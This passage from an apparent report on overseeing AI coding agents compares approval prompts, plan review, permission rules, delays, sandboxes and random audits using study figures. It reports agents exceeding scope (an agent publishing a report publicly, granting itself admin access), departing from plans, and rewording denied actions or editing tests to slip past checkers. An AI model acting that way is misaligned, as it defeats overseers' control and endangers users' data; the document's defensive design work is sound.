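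The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study, again with 12 people, participants found errors faster with this display, by 0.65 standard deviations. Accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few people. When participants missed an error, their confidence in the agent was 0.85 standard deviations higher with the new display. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

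The two studies are compatible because Hossain and colleagues gave people facts that directly contradicted the user's instructions, whereas a record of steps may not contain the fact that reveals the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents, ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

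Adding the agent's reasoning to the approval prompt may not help. Salerno and colleagues found that some software practitioners skipped the reasoning because it took too long to read. The prompt should instead state the fact most likely to change the decision, such as who owns the files or whether a backup exists.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

One decision about a plan can replace many decisions about individual actions. A user who wants old branches removed could approve a list of seven named branches. The system would then delete those seven without asking again and hold the deletion of any other branch for review.

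Many coding agents already write plans, but people don't always read them. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Some did so because they expected to inspect the finished code, but that inspection would come too late to prevent a permanent deletion included in the plan.

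Felder and colleagues then built a tool that marks a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria and lets people comment on each one. Sixteen participants planned one feature with this tool and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The researchers had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without supervision and traced what happened to the requirements participants had added.

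| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Added requirements that the agent followed | 11 of 18 (61%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |

The difference in time is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). The difference in requirements is weaker evidence because several requirements came from the same person and the two tools led people to add different kinds. Six of the seven failures in ordinary plan mode involved skipped tests, skipped final checks or a promise to deliver the work in stages.

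Participants also felt more in control with Waypoint, and 15 of 16 said it helped them better understand what the agent would do, but their scores on a short comprehension quiz did not differ significantly.

If reviewing one action takes two minutes, an 18-minute plan review takes as long as nine action reviews. It saves time only if it replaces more than nine. (The 18 minutes include time that the agent spent revising the plan, so the person's own share is smaller.)

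A plan also has to constrain the agent. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from their plans. If the user approves a plan and the trigger lets everything run, those departures happen without review. In a fail-closed version, the approved plan defines the authorization scope, and the trigger holds any operation or target outside it. The plan also gives the checker a stated scope, which sharply reduced its errors in earlier tests.

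### Rules that keep asking

Standing rules might also settle many actions at once, but they can fail if people leave the decision open. In one group of Yan's experiment, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But participants blocked only 39.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% in the group that reviewed every action. The difference remained when Yan left out participants who joined after the initial random assignment.

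The participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they saw (67%), compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. The experiment can't show why their approval rate was higher. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran did so automatically under an "allow" rule.

Every attempt to read private data in the experiment went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without a review or any loss of useful work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", and some chose "ask" instead, though they couldn't have known what the agent would attempt. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one known recipient and asking about new ones. People could decide more cases in advance with these rules because they wouldn't have to imagine every possible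 use.

### Waiting before an action runs

A delay gives people a chance to cancel an action without requiring them to approve it. RADAR uses one before it lands a change, and Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions.

If nobody objects during a delay, the action runs, so a delay fails open. Suppose a person looks at one in 20 waiting actions and catches 80% of the harmful ones among them. The delay then stops only 4% of the harmful actions. A delay is useful as a safeguard after other checks, as at Meta, but it can't replace review of an action that would cause serious damage.

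An automatic check can make better use of the waiting time. If a test takes five minutes to find a fault, a ten-minute delay lets the system cancel the change before it takes effect. This needs no one's attention, and the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the change.

Being able to undo an action gives only limited protection, because its consequences can remain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a local file does not retract a software release, and canceling a tool call does not remove data the tool has already copied. A reversibility rating should therefore cover an action's consequences as well as the command itself.

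### Narrower permissions and useful refusals

A sandbox can remove the need for a review by making the harm impossible. If an agent works on a copy of a database and has no password for the real one, nobody needs to check whether its commands would delete production data. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. This favors preventing dangerous actions over relying on people to notice them.

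OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox when too many ordinary actions reach Codex's checker. Users can allow specific commands or add a specific folder that the agent may write to. In OpenAI's example, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. If half of those came from one neighboring folder and one routine command, allowing both would reduce the number of reviews to 360.

Each permission also removes a chance to catch harm. Even a rule that permits only the command for running a project's tests can allow more than it appears to, because the agent may be able to edit the tests to include other code and then run them. An operator should check what a command can execute as well as how precisely the rule describes it.

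When a checker blocks an action, the refusal can save a review if it leads the agent to a safer method. Codex sends the agent the reason for a denial and instructs it to choose a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that this works in more than half of cases.

Anthropic describes a case in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. In another case, the user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, but it chose a role with full administrative control.

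After a denial, an agent can also look for a version of the same action that the checker will approve. Giving a reason for the denial helps an honest agent correct its approach, but it can also reveal which detail to change to get approval. Limits on repeated denials reduce this risk. An operator should also measure whether the alternative actions were safer, because a finished task doesn't prove that they were.

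### Auditing what got through

None of these designs shows which harmful actions it missed. A trigger's log shows the actions it stopped, but the harmful actions it let through look like harmless ones until somebody notices the damage. An operator can find some of them by auditing a random sample of the actions that ran without review.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies this method for payment fraud, where a model approves low-risk transactions and analysts examine doubtful ones. The system keeps approving a group of transactions automatically only while recent random audits show that the share of fraud is below a limit. If the evidence is too weak or too old, the group goes back to the analysts, so the method fails closed.

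Audits use some of the time that automation saves. Deng simulated audits on a set of online payments, with a three-day delay before each result became available.

| Share of transactions audited | Share that analysts had to review in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Auditing 5% provided too little evidence to automate as many transactions as higher rates allowed. Above 10%, the audits took more time than the additional automation saved. The best audit rate differed for other data.

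In one period, the system had results from 6,643 earlier audits, including 85 cases of fraud. From these it calculated that the fraud rate was at most 1.9%, below its 2% limit. It automatically approved 2,777 of 3,267 transactions. Analysts handled the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. The true fraud rate among the approved transactions was 1.48%.

Deng also proved that past audits alone can't guarantee a limit on the current risk, because the newest cases might differ from the old ones in ways nobody has observed. The operator therefore has to assume a limit on how fast the risk can change. For a single test at 95% confidence, 149 audits without an error are enough to support a 2% limit on the risk if it is stable. If the operator allows for a rise of one percentage point since the audits, the operator needs 299. For agents, a new model or tool could make the old audits almost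 worthless.

Harmful agent actions are also much rarer than fraud was in that example. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful and the trigger lets through 17% of those 10, or 1.7 on average. A random audit of 300 of the actions that ran would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one. A 95% chance would take about 17,600 audits.

An operator can reduce that number by auditing risky actions more often than minor ones. If the system audits one in 10 deletions and one in 1,000 file edits, each harmful deletion it finds counts as 10 in the estimate and each harmful edit as 1,000. The system must still audit some edits, because otherwise the operator would learn nothing about dangers that the trigger wrongly classifies as minor.

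Deng's simulation assumed that every audit gave the right answer. If an auditor caught only half of the harmful actions, the operator would underestimate the miss rate by a factor of two. But an auditor can take longer than someone answering a prompt, because the agent isn't waiting, and may already be able to see the results of the action. The operator can also mix in known harmful examples to measure the auditor's catch rate.

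An audit comes too late to prevent the harm it finds, but it is useful for correcting the trigger before the same mistake happens again. Audits therefore suit frequent, repairable actions better than rare, catastrophic ones.

### Errors reduced and errors added

| Design | Errors it reduces | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for sources with a good record | Needless reviews of routine work | Misses when a trusted source changes or its record is too short |
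| Checker in place of a person | Misses from inattention, and needless interruptions | Misses when the checker lacks a rule or an attacker misleads it |
| Better evidence at the prompt | Approvals of actions whose harm was hidden | More refusals of good actions, and false confidence if the summary is wrong |
| Plan approval | Misunderstandings about the task, and repeated prompts | Misses when people skim the plan or the agent departs from it |
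| Standing rules | Repeated prompts, if the rule settles the case | Misses under a broad "allow", false blocks under a broad "never" |
| Delay with a chance to cancel | Some misses that a person or a test notices in time | Misses when nobody looks, if the delay replaces a review |
| Narrow sandbox permissions | Harm outside the boundary, and needless reviews of permitted work | Misses inside the boundary, especially if a permitted command can run other code |
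| Refusal that suggests a safer route | Tasks abandoned after a block, and questions to the user | Misses when the agent finds a harmful route that the checker approves |
| Random audits | Repeated misses that would otherwise stay hidden | False reassurance if the sample is small, old or poorly reviewed |
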